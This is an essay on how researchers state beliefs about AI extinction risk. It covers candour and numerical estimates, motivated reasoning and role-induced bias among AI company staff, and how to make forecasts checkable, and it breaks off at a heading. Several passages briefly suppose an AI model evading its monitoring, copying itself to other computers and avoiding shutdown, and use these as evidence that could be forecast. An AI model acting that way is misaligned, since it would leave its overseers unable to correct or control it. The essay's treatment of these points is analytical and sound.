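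These were all facts about the present or past, which someone could in principle look up. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) included a forecast. Some of the 2,309 British adults in the study were told that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week, and others were given a figure for the past week. Adding a range (371 to 1,081 for the forecast) had no significant effect on trust. Saying only that there was "some uncertainty" lowered trust in the number, but not in its source. In a larger study of 10,519 people in twelve countries, the vague statement did slightly lower trust in the source. But Kerr and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which people who saw a range for future COVID deaths trusted scientists less than those who saw a single number.

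Admitting uncertainty did not raise trust in any of the experiments by Kerr and colleagues. Candour probably won't make speakers more popular, but there is little evidence that it will make trust in them collapse. A small fall in trust may even be the right response, because readers who learn that a number could be wrong should rely on it less.

The experiments are less helpful on whether to give a number for AI risk at all. Every participant saw numbers from official or scientific sources, and nobody saw a statement like "I'm fairly worried" without a number. The ranges were also fairly narrow, and people might react quite differently to a range of 1% to 50% for human extinction. The results do suggest that a speaker who has given a figure should follow it with a range instead of saying that it is all very uncertain.

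### Can a speaker leave values out?

Cantrill and Soares disagree partly about whether it is worse to frighten people for nothing or to fail to warn them. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can stay out of such questions. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

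Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. A batch of polio vaccine might be meant for children or for animals, and no single standard of proof suits both uses. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability. Jeffrey thought this was a mistake, because being 90% confident of something doesn't require you to accept a second claim about your confidence.

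Katie Steele argued in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012) that even if a scientist's beliefs are free of values, advisers often have to report them on a coarse scale that doesn't fit them. Suppose a climate scientist's credence in some outcome runs from 60% to 75%. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" starts at 66%, and "about as likely as not" ends there. Either term misstates part of her belief, and to choose between them she has to ask whether it would be worse to overstate the danger or to understate it.

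Choosing between "worried" and "hopeful" about AI is the same kind of choice on an even coarser scale. Suppose a researcher has a credence *p* in catastrophe. Saying "hopeful" has a cost *M* if the catastrophe comes, and saying "worried" has a cost *F* if it doesn't. "Worried" has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a researcher thinks false reassurance is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, she should say "worried" whenever she puts the risk above 10%. If she thinks it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Two researchers who both put the risk at 5% could therefore describe themselves in opposite ways and both be sincere. Their listeners would assume that they disagree about AI, when they actually disagree about how much worse false reassurance is than a false alarm.

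A figure such as 5% separates the two questions much better, as Jeffrey wanted, but it doesn't remove values entirely. Someone whose credence ranges from 5% to 30% still has to choose a figure, and may pick 30% because she fears complacency or 5% because she fears panic. Giving the whole range avoids most of that choice. Her values also affect her decision to talk about extinction instead of, say, unemployment, but listeners can see that choice.

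### Does candour require a number?

Candour requires giving listeners roughly the right idea of how strong a belief is. Someone can do that without a number by saying, "I think we'll probably survive, but I wouldn't board a plane with these odds." Candour doesn't require people to give numbers they don't have, so Jason Wolfe's "I don't know" was candid.

A true statement can fail this test. Someone who believes the risk is 40%, but says "there is some risk" because he expects people to take that to mean 2%, has deceived them as much as if he had said 2%. He can check by asking whether his listeners would be shocked to learn what he thinks. Lina Khan might have failed the test by calling herself an optimist if she hadn't gone on to say 15%. A number given alone passes the test, but it can still mislead people about the evidence behind it.

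The case for giving a number is strongest when a speaker already has one in mind and a listener asks for it. The speaker may have good reasons to keep it private, such as a duty to her employer or worry about how the press would report it. She can say that she has a figure and would rather not share it, which is frustrating for the listener but honest. She is not being candid if she says that nobody can put a number on the risk when she has already done so herself.

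## How far do prior commitments shape what people say they believe?

People can be honest about what they believe and still be mistaken about why they believe it. In motivated reasoning, people reason towards a conclusion they want to reach. In rationalisation, they find reasons for a view or a choice after reaching it on other grounds. People who do either are usually sincere, unlike those who make the softened public statements that Jacob Coxon complained about.

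### How a commitment turns into a belief

Suppose a man takes a job at an AI company. The company pays him partly in shares, most of his new friends work there, and he has told his parents that the work is safe. He now has reasons to want the risk from AI to be low. Without deciding to, he starts to hold reassuring and alarming reports to different standards. He asks whether he can believe the reassuring ones and whether he must believe the alarming ones, a contrast that the psychologist Thomas Gilovich drew. So he looks for flaws in an alarming report and finds some, as one can in almost any report. When somebody asks months later why he is optimistic, he lists the reassuring reports and sincerely thinks they convinced him. He doesn't mention the shares, because he never consciously weighed them.

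Small differences in scrutiny add up quickly. Say he started with a 20% credence in catastrophe, or odds of 4 to 1 against, and read ten reports, five on each side, each strong enough to double the odds in its direction. A fair reader would end up at 20%. If he accepts all five reassuring reports but dismisses three of the alarming ones, the odds lengthen to 32 to 1 and his credence drops to 3%. A woman whose career depends on the danger being real could also start at 20%, do the reverse with the same reports, and finish at 67%. Both went wrong by looking less hard for flaws in the reports they liked, though every flaw they did find may be genuine.

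### Sides handed out at random

The man's case can't show that the job caused his optimism, since he may have taken the job because he was already optimistic. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the commitments.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate over a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Both people knew they had read the same 27 pages of testimony. They had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and delay cost them both money. If they failed, the payment was set at $30,560, the amount a judge had chosen. Among pairs who learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of pairs who learned it afterwards.

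The late group had the same reasons to bargain hard, so greed can't explain the difference. According to Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, the design rests on the hypothesis that people find it easier to take in information in a biased way than to distort an unbiased estimate they have already made. The participants also guessed the judge's award before negotiating and could earn a bonus for accuracy. In an earlier study with the same case, people on the plaintiff's side guessed $14,527 more on average than those on the defendant's side, according to *Behavioral Approach to Law & Economics* (1998).

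The true effect on settlement is probably smaller than the gap between 28% and 6%. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their side first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and the statistical analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, because the effect was in the same direction and people's self-serving weighing of the arguments accounted for the drop in settlements.

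The evidence that a role changes people's predictions is firmer. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, asked 391 law students to predict the outcome of a Supreme Court case they had just argued in class, on sides he had assigned more or less at random. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued for the other side. Most students had known their side for 40 minutes or less. In some classes, Spamann reminded half the students that he now wanted the opinion of a neutral observer, but the reminder made no detectable difference.

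Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to help either. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that people who were told about it expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Asking people to write down the weaknesses in their own case did help. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others, and the two sides' guesses of what the judge would award were about $4,700 apart rather than about $21,800. With only 49 pairs, the percentages are imprecise, but the result suggests that people overlook the evidence against their own side until someone makes them look for it.

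Teachers' unions and school boards have much more at stake than these students, who had almost nothing. Babcock and two colleagues asked union and school board presidents in Pennsylvania to list the school districts comparable to their own. Each side had reason to shade its answer in a negotiation, but here only the researchers would see it. Even so, the districts listed by union presidents paid teachers an average of $27,633, while those listed by board presidents paid $26,922. The gap was about 2.4% of a teacher's salary, whereas the last offers before a strike were typically about 1% apart. Where the union's list averaged $1,000 more than the board's, a strike was 49% more likely.

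In arguments about AI, optimists compare it with electricity, and pessimists compare it with the arrival of modern humans among the Neanderthals. Both comparisons have some merit, and people can pick the convenient one without noticing that convenience influenced their choice.

### When nobody has anything to gain

A bias towards one's own side may not need a motive. Spamann prefers to call it "role-induced", because other researchers found that it lasts after people have given up the role and no longer gain from it. He thinks this fits a general tendency to keep one's beliefs consistent. In an experiment by Carlson and Russo, reported by Newswise, students worked through the evidence in a mock trial and recorded after each item which side it favoured and which verdict they were leaning towards. Three quarters of them distorted new evidence at least somewhat in favour of the verdict they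 were already leaning towards. They had no stake in either verdict, and they had been told in a court video not to form hasty opinions.

A journalist with no shares or friends in the AI industry can still end up with a lopsided view of AI if the first persuasive thing she read was a warning or a debunking. Checking who profits from a belief would not reveal this bias.

An investigator's bias can also affect the judgments of people who review the evidence later. Autor describes an experiment by Kassin and colleagues in which people played detectives and questioned suspects about a $100 theft. The researchers told some detectives that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that only 20% were. Outsiders who listened to tapes of the interviews judged 40% of suspects guilty when the detective had expected guilt and 30% when the detective had expected innocence. This difference is small enough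 that it could be due to chance. If it is real, it matters for AI safety tests, because a team that expects its model to be harmless may probe it gently, and outsiders would then be too reassured by the results even if they read them fairly.

### Defending an answer one never gave

The last step in the mechanism, in which a person mistakes her reasons for the cause of her belief, is hard to observe because normally only she has any access to the cause. In 2005 the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, with two colleagues, found a way to study it. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Then they sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People caught only about a quarter of these switches. In what psychologists call choice blindness, those who missed a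 switch explained the choice quite fluently, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg did the same with moral opinions in 2012. A hundred and sixty people filled in a questionnaire on a clipboard that secretly reversed two of the statements they had rated, so that someone who had agreed with a principle now seemed to have agreed with its opposite. When the researchers went through the answers with them, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and about half argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had originally said.

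In a 2018 follow-up, Strandberg and his colleagues reversed some of people's answers to political questions. People's attitudes moved towards the false answers and were still shifted a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those asked to give reasons. A scientist who improvises a defence of "cautiously optimistic" for a reporter may therefore believe it more firmly the next day without having learned anything new.

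These experiments show that people can explain a choice with reasons that can't have caused it, and can't tell by introspection that they are doing so. Evan Hubinger's or Yann LeCun's account of what convinced him is therefore weak evidence of what actually did. The experiments don't suggest that a researcher's opinion on extinction is an accident, because someone who has argued about AI for ten years would surely notice if somebody reversed her answer.

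### Wishes, and how far they reach

People tend to favour evidence for what they already believe, so an experiment on wishful thinking has to separate wishes from beliefs. Anthony Bastardi, Eric Uhlmann and Lee Ross did this in 2011 by studying people who all initially said that home care was better for young children than day care, though some planned to use day care for their own children. Everyone read about two studies that used different methods, one favouring home care and the other day care, and the experimenters varied which method was paired with which result. The people who planned to use day care judged the study favouring it to be sounder, whichever method it used, and afterwards largely gave up the belief that home care was better. The people who planned to use home care made no such change.

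So the parents' planned choice mattered more than their starting belief. Someone who thinks AI risk is high but works at an AI company anyway is in much the same position, and one would expect her estimate of the risk to fall over time. However, the parents chose their own plans, and those who chose day care may have been less attached to home care from the start, which weakens the comparison.

Ziva Kunda, whose 1990 review set out the modern theory of motivated reasoning, thought that people can't believe something merely because they want to. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they succeed. In one experiment she covered, introverts who had learned that extraverts do better in life came to see themselves as less introverted, but not as extraverts.

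This limit is looser for AI. An engineer can't convince himself that a bridge will hold if load tests show that it won't. Nobody has load tests for superintelligence, so a neutral observer would accept quite a wide range of estimates as reasonable. Kunda's account therefore suggests that commitments can move someone a long way within that range, say from 20% to 3%, but are unlikely to move a well-informed person to a figure that all the evidence contradicts.

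Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization is Rational* (2020) that inventing reasons after the fact can be useful. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or custom, which may reflect information they have never put into words. By asking what beliefs would have made an action sensible, and then adopting them, people can recover some of that information and use it elsewhere. Suppose an engineer turns down a well-paid job at an AI company on a vague feeling, and only later works out that the managers had dodged all her questions about safety. Her reason may be a good one even though she came up with it after deciding.

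Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel replied that Cushman had picked an unusual kind of rationalisation. In the more typical kind, they argued, someone starts with a conclusion she favours for bad reasons, and rationalising does harm by stopping her from checking it. Jake Quilty-Dunn objected that people rationalise mainly to protect a good opinion of themselves, which may be useful to them but isn't a way of finding things out.

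Whether Cushman's defence works in a particular case depends on what prompted the original choice. The managers' behaviour prompted the engineer's unease, so reasons built on that unease might be informative. If she had taken the job for the salary, any beliefs she formed to justify that choice would contain information about the salary but not about extinction.

### Who would be glad to be right?

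Timothy Gowers openly admits that he avoided the subject of AI extinction partly because he feared the duties it might bring. He compares this with never having read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, because someone had told him that nobody could read it and stay a meat eater. He put off reading the book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky for similar reasons. He now thinks his arguments against the danger were the ones that come to mind first and have well-known answers. He had a motive not to look further, and his arguments seemed good enough as long as he didn't.

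Gowers later cut down on meat because of climate change, and then found that he cared more about animals. Cushman might say that he had inferred a value from his own behaviour. It is at least as likely that the question had become safe to think about, because caring about animals would no longer require him to change his diet. Prior commitments could now have the opposite effect on his views about AI, since he sits on the advisory panel of a safety institute and would find it slightly awkward to conclude that the danger is negligible.

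Andrew Ng helped start Google Brain and the teaching company Coursera. His October 2024 letter in The Batch, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, lists several motives for warning about AI. According to Ng, large companies want rules that burden their competitors, entrepreneurs want investors to think their technology is powerful, and others want attention or the chance to play the saviour. Some hope to sell services that help companies comply with the new rules. He also describes a slower process that needs no dishonesty, in which someone makes a mild remark about danger, receives praise for it, makes a stronger one, and then feels bound to stay consistent.

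That is a plausible description of how a commitment grows, but Ng gives no data, and optimists can just as easily win applause for mocking doomsayers and then feel bound to keep doing it. Ng told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the chance of AI causing extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, notes that Ng's wording had barely changed three years later, despite all the developments in AI. This could be consistency bias, or he may have been right all along and seen no reason to change. He also has business interests in AI, including a company that teaches it and a fund that starts AI companies.

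Ng himself writes that motives are hard to guess, that people should state their own, and that arguments about the substance matter most. He discloses that he strongly favours open source. He was less careful in September 2026, when he told Bloomberg TV that the industry was stoking fears of catastrophe for publicity and to shape regulation. Constantin reported that people were imitating one another rather than running a coordinated campaign.

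Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies depend on, so he has more money at stake than almost anyone. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Huang put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0%. Huang said the warnings made no sense to him coming from the people who gave them, so those people must have ulterior reasons. This inference assumes that the warnings are unreasonable, which is the point in dispute. A pessimist who explained Huang's 0% by his share price would be making the same mistake. Nvidia's profits also can't explain why Gary Marcus, who has spent years criticising the AI companies, dismisses extinction by 2030 too.

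Drake Thomas of Anthropic answered the charge of marketing in a post in which he offered to burn his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. He insisted that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo asked whether they would still do it once Anthropic's planned sale of shares had brought in billions. The question is fair, because no one is selling a better chance of survival and so nobody can hold him to the offer. Thomas's word is decent evidence that he isn't lying, but poor evidence that money has no influence on him, because the people in the lawsuit experiments also thought they were immune.

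Giving up money is more convincing evidence of a belief than offering to give it up. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and pointed out that he no longer gained from a higher valuation. That removes a financial motive, but people who have given up a lot of money over a danger also have a reason to keep believing in it, because it would be painful to learn that the danger wasn't real.

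Pessimists can have more at stake than the donations that Tim Tyler had in mind. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reports that LeCun has called the people who predict catastrophe "apocalyptic cults". The phrase is an insult, but there is a reasonable worry behind it. Someone whose friends, partner and employer all think that AI will probably kill everyone would lose a great deal by deciding that it won't, including the sense that her work is the most important in the world.

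But pessimists also have a strong motive to find the danger smaller than they thought, because then they and their children would get to live. This motive conflicts with the others. Staff at a safety-minded AI company have even more conflicting motives. They have reason to think AI is powerful, because the value of their shares depends on it, dangerous, because that makes their caution valuable, and yet manageable, because otherwise they ought to stop. A critic can pick whichever motive fits the opinion he wants to discredit, but this doesn't explain much, because he could have explained the opposite opinion equally well.

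### Did the job change them, or did they choose the job?

Suppose 60% of a company's safety team is very worried about extinction, compared with 20% of researchers in the field. This could result from selection or from influence. Say the field has 1,000 researchers, 200 of them worried. Under selection, 60 of the worried researchers and 40 of the other 800 join the team, and nobody changes their mind. Under influence, the company hires 100 researchers at random, 20 of them worried, and the atmosphere there leads another 40 to become worried. A survey taken afterwards would give the same result in both cases.

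Spamann cites a study in which practising lawyers' predictions leaned towards the side they were working for, but lawyers partly choose their side, so here too their views may have influenced the choice. His experiment with students shows that working for a side can influence predictions within an hour. It doesn't show how much of the difference among practising lawyers, or among AI researchers, comes from this influence.

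As with Yudkowsky's early papers, the best evidence is when people first stated their views. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that Dario Amodei was already debating the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, so his shares can't have caused his fear. Similarly, Alexander notes that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried, but running that company can't have caused his lack of worry, because he was attacking doomsayers while he still worked for Meta.

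Knowing when someone formed an opinion can rule out a particular motive, but not every kind of influence. In 2013 Amodei was talking to the people who worried most about AI, and they may have persuaded him through their arguments or because he enjoyed their company. An old opinion is also a commitment, since someone who has warned about something for thirteen years would find it embarrassing to stop.

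Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside. He cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, more than half of whom put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. This makes it very hard to argue that the fear comes from owning company shares. But the survey doesn't show that the two groups are equally concerned, because nobody has asked a representative sample of company staff the same question. His individual examples, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI, became known because they spoke out, so they may not be typical.

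Researchers could separate selection from influence if companies let them follow the same people over time.

| What to measure | If selection explains the worry | If influence explains it |
|---|---|---|
| estimates before people join | already high | close to the rest of the field |
| change in the first year, compared with applicants who narrowly missed the job | about the same in both groups | larger among those who got it |
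| staff whom a company places on safety or product teams by lot | no gap opens | a gap opens and grows |
| estimates some years after leaving | stay high | tend to drift back |

The comparison with rejected applicants matters because AI keeps changing. Suppose new hires' average estimate of AI risk rises from 20% to 30% in a year. If the estimate among applicants who narrowly missed the job rises from 20% to 28%, most of the new hires' increase came from news everybody saw, and joining the team accounts for only two points.

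The average worry among a company's staff also depends on who leaves. Coxon and Alex Turner both left their companies while deeply worried, which probably lowered the average without making any of the remaining staff calmer. Similarly, Samuel Marks's observation that senior employees at Anthropic are more concerned could mean that working there makes people afraid, that less worried people go elsewhere, or that senior staff know more.

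If safety staff changed their views because the job taught them something, the change isn't a bias. To tell learning from conformity, researchers could ask safety staff and outsiders to forecast things that will be settled within a year, such as whether a new model will try to evade its monitoring. If the staff's fears came from better information, their forecasts should be more accurate than the outsiders'. If they merely picked up their fears from colleagues, they would probably predict too many disasters.

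### A bad origin and a good argument

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for concluding that a claim is false because of where it came from. If Huang found an arithmetical error in someone's estimate of extinction risk, it would be an error no matter how much he earns from chips. But many statements about AI risk come without an argument. When an expert says only that he is or isn't worried, listeners have to rely on the expert's judgement, so his interests matter a good deal.

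How much a speaker's prior commitments matter depends on how likely he would have been to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. She expects a disinterested expert to call it safe 80% of the time if it is safe and 30% of the time if it is dangerous. She expects a chip executive to call it safe 99% of the time if it is safe and 90% of the time if it is dangerous. If the expert calls the system safe, her credence that it is dangerous should fall to about 9%, but if the executive does, it should fall only to about 19%.

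| Who speaks | After "it's safe" | After "it's dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| disinterested expert | 9% | 47% |
| chip executive | 19% | 71% |

The executive's reassurance barely changes her view, because he would have given it in almost any case. It doesn't show that the system is dangerous either, though people seem to think so when they treat a conflict of interest as a refutation. But a warning from him would change her view more than one from the expert.

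Listeners can't agree on which statements about AI go against the interest of a speaker at an AI company. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. If a warning of extinction frightens investors off, Hubinger's post is like the executive's warning and deserves extra weight. If Ng is right that danger makes a product sound valuable, the post is closer to the executive's reassurance and deserves very little weight. The reaction in September, which included calls for a boycott, suggests that the first view is closer to the truth, but a listener who is unsure should give the post a weight somewhere between the two.

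A biased source is also a reason to check what an argument leaves out. A barrister can mislead a jury with only true statements by omitting whatever would help the other side. Someone reading Ng on the motives of people who warn about AI, or Alexander on why those motives don't explain the warnings, can test each step but should also ask what a capable opponent would have added.

The hardest case is one's own belief. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people of his generation who studied at Oxford mostly accepted a certain distinction in the philosophy of language, while those who studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Both groups were clever and knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction but was fairly sure he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. That didn't make the distinction false, but it made it harder for him to keep believing that the arguments had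 settled the matter for him. An AI researcher who suspects she would hold the opposite view if her first job had been at a different company is in the same position. She can keep her view, but she has reason to hold it less firmly than the arguments alone seem to warrant.

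## How can a general view be stated so that others can use and check it?

Someone who has allowed for her own bias still has to state her view in a form that other people can act on. How exact the statement needs to be depends on what they have to decide.

### When a decision needs a number

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit of money and removes a tenth of the risk of losing 1,000 units. If the risk is *p*, the safeguard saves 0.1 × 1,000 × *p*, or 100*p* units on average, so it pays when

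100*p* > 1, or *p* > 1%.

An adviser who puts the risk "somewhere from 5% to 50%" has settled the matter despite the wide range, because the safeguard then saves between 5 and 50 units. "Somewhere from 0.1% to 10%" doesn't settle it, because the range falls on both sides of the 1% threshold. Taking the middle of the range doesn't help, because the answer depends on how you calculate the middle. The average of the two figures is about 5%, well above the threshold, but 1% is also in the middle, because it is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher one.

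Aryeh Englander, who has studied AI risk assessment for a doctorate, recommends starting from thresholds like this one. People should first ask at what probabilities their decision would change, and then estimate a rough range for p(doom) from models and expert judgement. If they would make the same choices at any probability from 10% to 90%, and their whole range lies within those limits, they don't need to refine the estimate.

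If the range crosses a threshold, Englander would next ask whether more research is worth its price. Say the adviser thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. If she buys the safeguard now, she loses 0.9 units in the first case and gains 9 in the second, an average gain of 4.05. With a perfect study, she would buy only in the second case, which raises the average to 4.5. She should therefore pay at most 0.45 units for a perfect study, and less for an ordinary one.

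He would split the question into parts only when research is worth the money, and would then ask economists about the economic parts and AI researchers about the technical ones. This can be a huge job. He and his colleagues published an unfinished, 147-page attempt to map the parts of the problem.

A good estimate of the risk may not be enough either. If the safeguard removes only a hundredth of the risk, it is worth its cost only when the risk is above 10%. Someone who can't tell whether it removes a tenth or a hundredth couldn't decide whether to use it even if she knew that the risk was exactly 5%. But she doesn't need to know the risk to choose between two safeguards that cost the same, since the one that removes more of it is better at any level of risk.

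A danger can be worth investigating at a much lower probability than would justify expensive action. *Big bang, low bar* criticises a *Nature* editorial that dismissed warnings about AI as fearmongering. It argues that even a small chance of an extreme loss deserves attention, so anyone who dismisses the warnings needs to be very sure that the chance is tiny. This is a good argument for attention and research, but it doesn't justify every precaution. For example, a halt to AI development that cost 100 units and halved the risk would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 20%.

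A number is hardest to avoid when different people have to apply the same rule. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes giving forecasting systems read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. The systems would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months, and regulation would depend on their estimates. If the trigger were "a serious risk" rather than a stated probability, the company and the regulator would argue about whether the estimate was high enough.

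The rule must also define what counts as a disaster. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), a chance that high would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. But the panel counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, so its 10% is very different from a 10% chance of extinction.

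### Which form is harder to bend?

The experiments on choice blindness showed that people can defend a view they never held. This is easier when nobody wrote the original view down, so a dated figure is a useful record. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He had included figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. He later checked them and found they were too low, as he reported in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). If he had written only that progress would be fast, he could have declared himself right without learning that he had underestimated it.

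Dated figures also let readers see how a view changes. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes updated forecasts of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In three months, one of its forecasters moved his median date from late 2029 to mid 2028, a change he would have hidden by saying "fairly soon" both times. The group listed its reasons, including data from newly tested models, so readers can judge whether they justify a shift of more than a year.

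A vague forecast can be made to fit whatever happens. Harford gives the example of a pundit who says that a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis" without defining a crisis or setting a deadline. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts saw a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Anyone who had predicted that "governments will step in" could have claimed success, but the suspension didn't meet the survey's definition because the models had already been released. The strict wording kept the forecasters from counting it as a success, but it also meant that the score left out a clear sign of what governments were willing to do.

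But exact forecasts aren't always sincere. Harford tells of a court astrologer whom Louis XI of France planned to execute. The king asked him to predict his own death, and to save his life the astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king.

People can also give a figure to show that they belong to a group. In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Yudkowsky complains that he had just persuaded people to stop trading dates for advanced AI at parties when they started trading p(doom) instead. If everybody at the party says 20%, a newcomer can fit in by saying 20% but would have to explain an answer of 2%. Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction. They have to answer that in words, and their answers show much more about how they expect AI to work.

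*Deliberation and confidence change* cites evidence that people become more confident of a claim after endorsing it, and argues that this can be reasonable if they expected objections and heard none. For claims about AI, that depends on who was listening, since silence from like-minded colleagues is poor evidence. Confidence can grow this way whether people state a view in words or as a number, but a number makes the change easier to notice. Someone whose estimate rises from 2% to 40% can describe herself as "concerned" throughout.

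A figure alone leaves out the reason for a view. Suppose a woman says she is worried because nobody can tell when a model is deceiving its testers. If somebody invents a reliable test, she must either become less worried or find another reason, and her listeners will notice which she does. If she had said only "10%", she could have changed her reason without anyone knowing. Giving a reason along with a dated figure makes it easier for others to notice when either her reason or her level of confidence changes.

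### Naming the evidence in advance

She can go further and say what would change her mind. Suppose she puts the risk at 5% and says she would raise it to 15% if tests next year caught a model copying itself to other computers and avoiding shutdown. If she gives that result a 20% chance, a clean result should lower her estimate to 2.5%, because

0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%.

People tend to say only how a bad result would change their view. If a clean result would leave her at 5%, her two possible estimates would average 7%, so she should say 7% now. She can make the same commitment without numbers by saying that the bad result would alarm her and a clean one would reassure her a little. Listeners couldn't check the arithmetic, but they could see whether she reacted as she said she would.

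### Nearer events

Forecasters can at least score predictions of smaller disasters. The project that Harford describes is Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), in which several AI models research the questions on the web each week and give probabilities with a short rationale and their main sources. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first published results, the medians of four models. The table compares them with the median answers of human experts in the institute's May and June survey, for a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

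| By the end of | AIRO's models | Experts | Experts, if progress is slow | Experts, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 2% | 10% |

Harford reported a figure below 5% for 2050, while the figure at launch was 6%. The forecasts may have changed between weekly runs, so it helps to quote them with a date. The four models' forecasts for 2050 also ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so replacing one model could shift the median.

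Forecasts of smaller events are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would come by 2031. Multiplying that by their 62% gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031, which people can check against what happens in the next few years.

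One such result would reveal little. If no event happens by 2031, someone who gave a 16% chance and someone who gave 2% will both have expected that. Comparing forecasters by their scores takes many questions. A software failure that did $100 billion of damage without hurting anyone would also be weak evidence about extinction.

The 2022 tournament shows how hard it is to judge long-term forecasts by accuracy on near-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on these overall. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters', so at least one group was far off, but the scores don't show which.

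Forecasters have also done worse on AI than on other subjects. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that both have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, both gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, that year. One surprise at 5% proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but Todd also found that superforecasters had underestimated the pace of AI progress across the board.

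This matters for their risk estimates, because the experts in the table thought the risk by 2050 was five times higher if progress was rapid. Suppose an expert accepts their figures of 5% for rapid progress and 1% for slow progress, and thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance and slow progress 75%. Her overall figure is 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1%, or 2%. If she then learns that rapid progress has the 75% chance and slow progress the 25%, her overall figure doubles to 4%, although she hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous either kind of progress is.

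### Forecasts with an "if"

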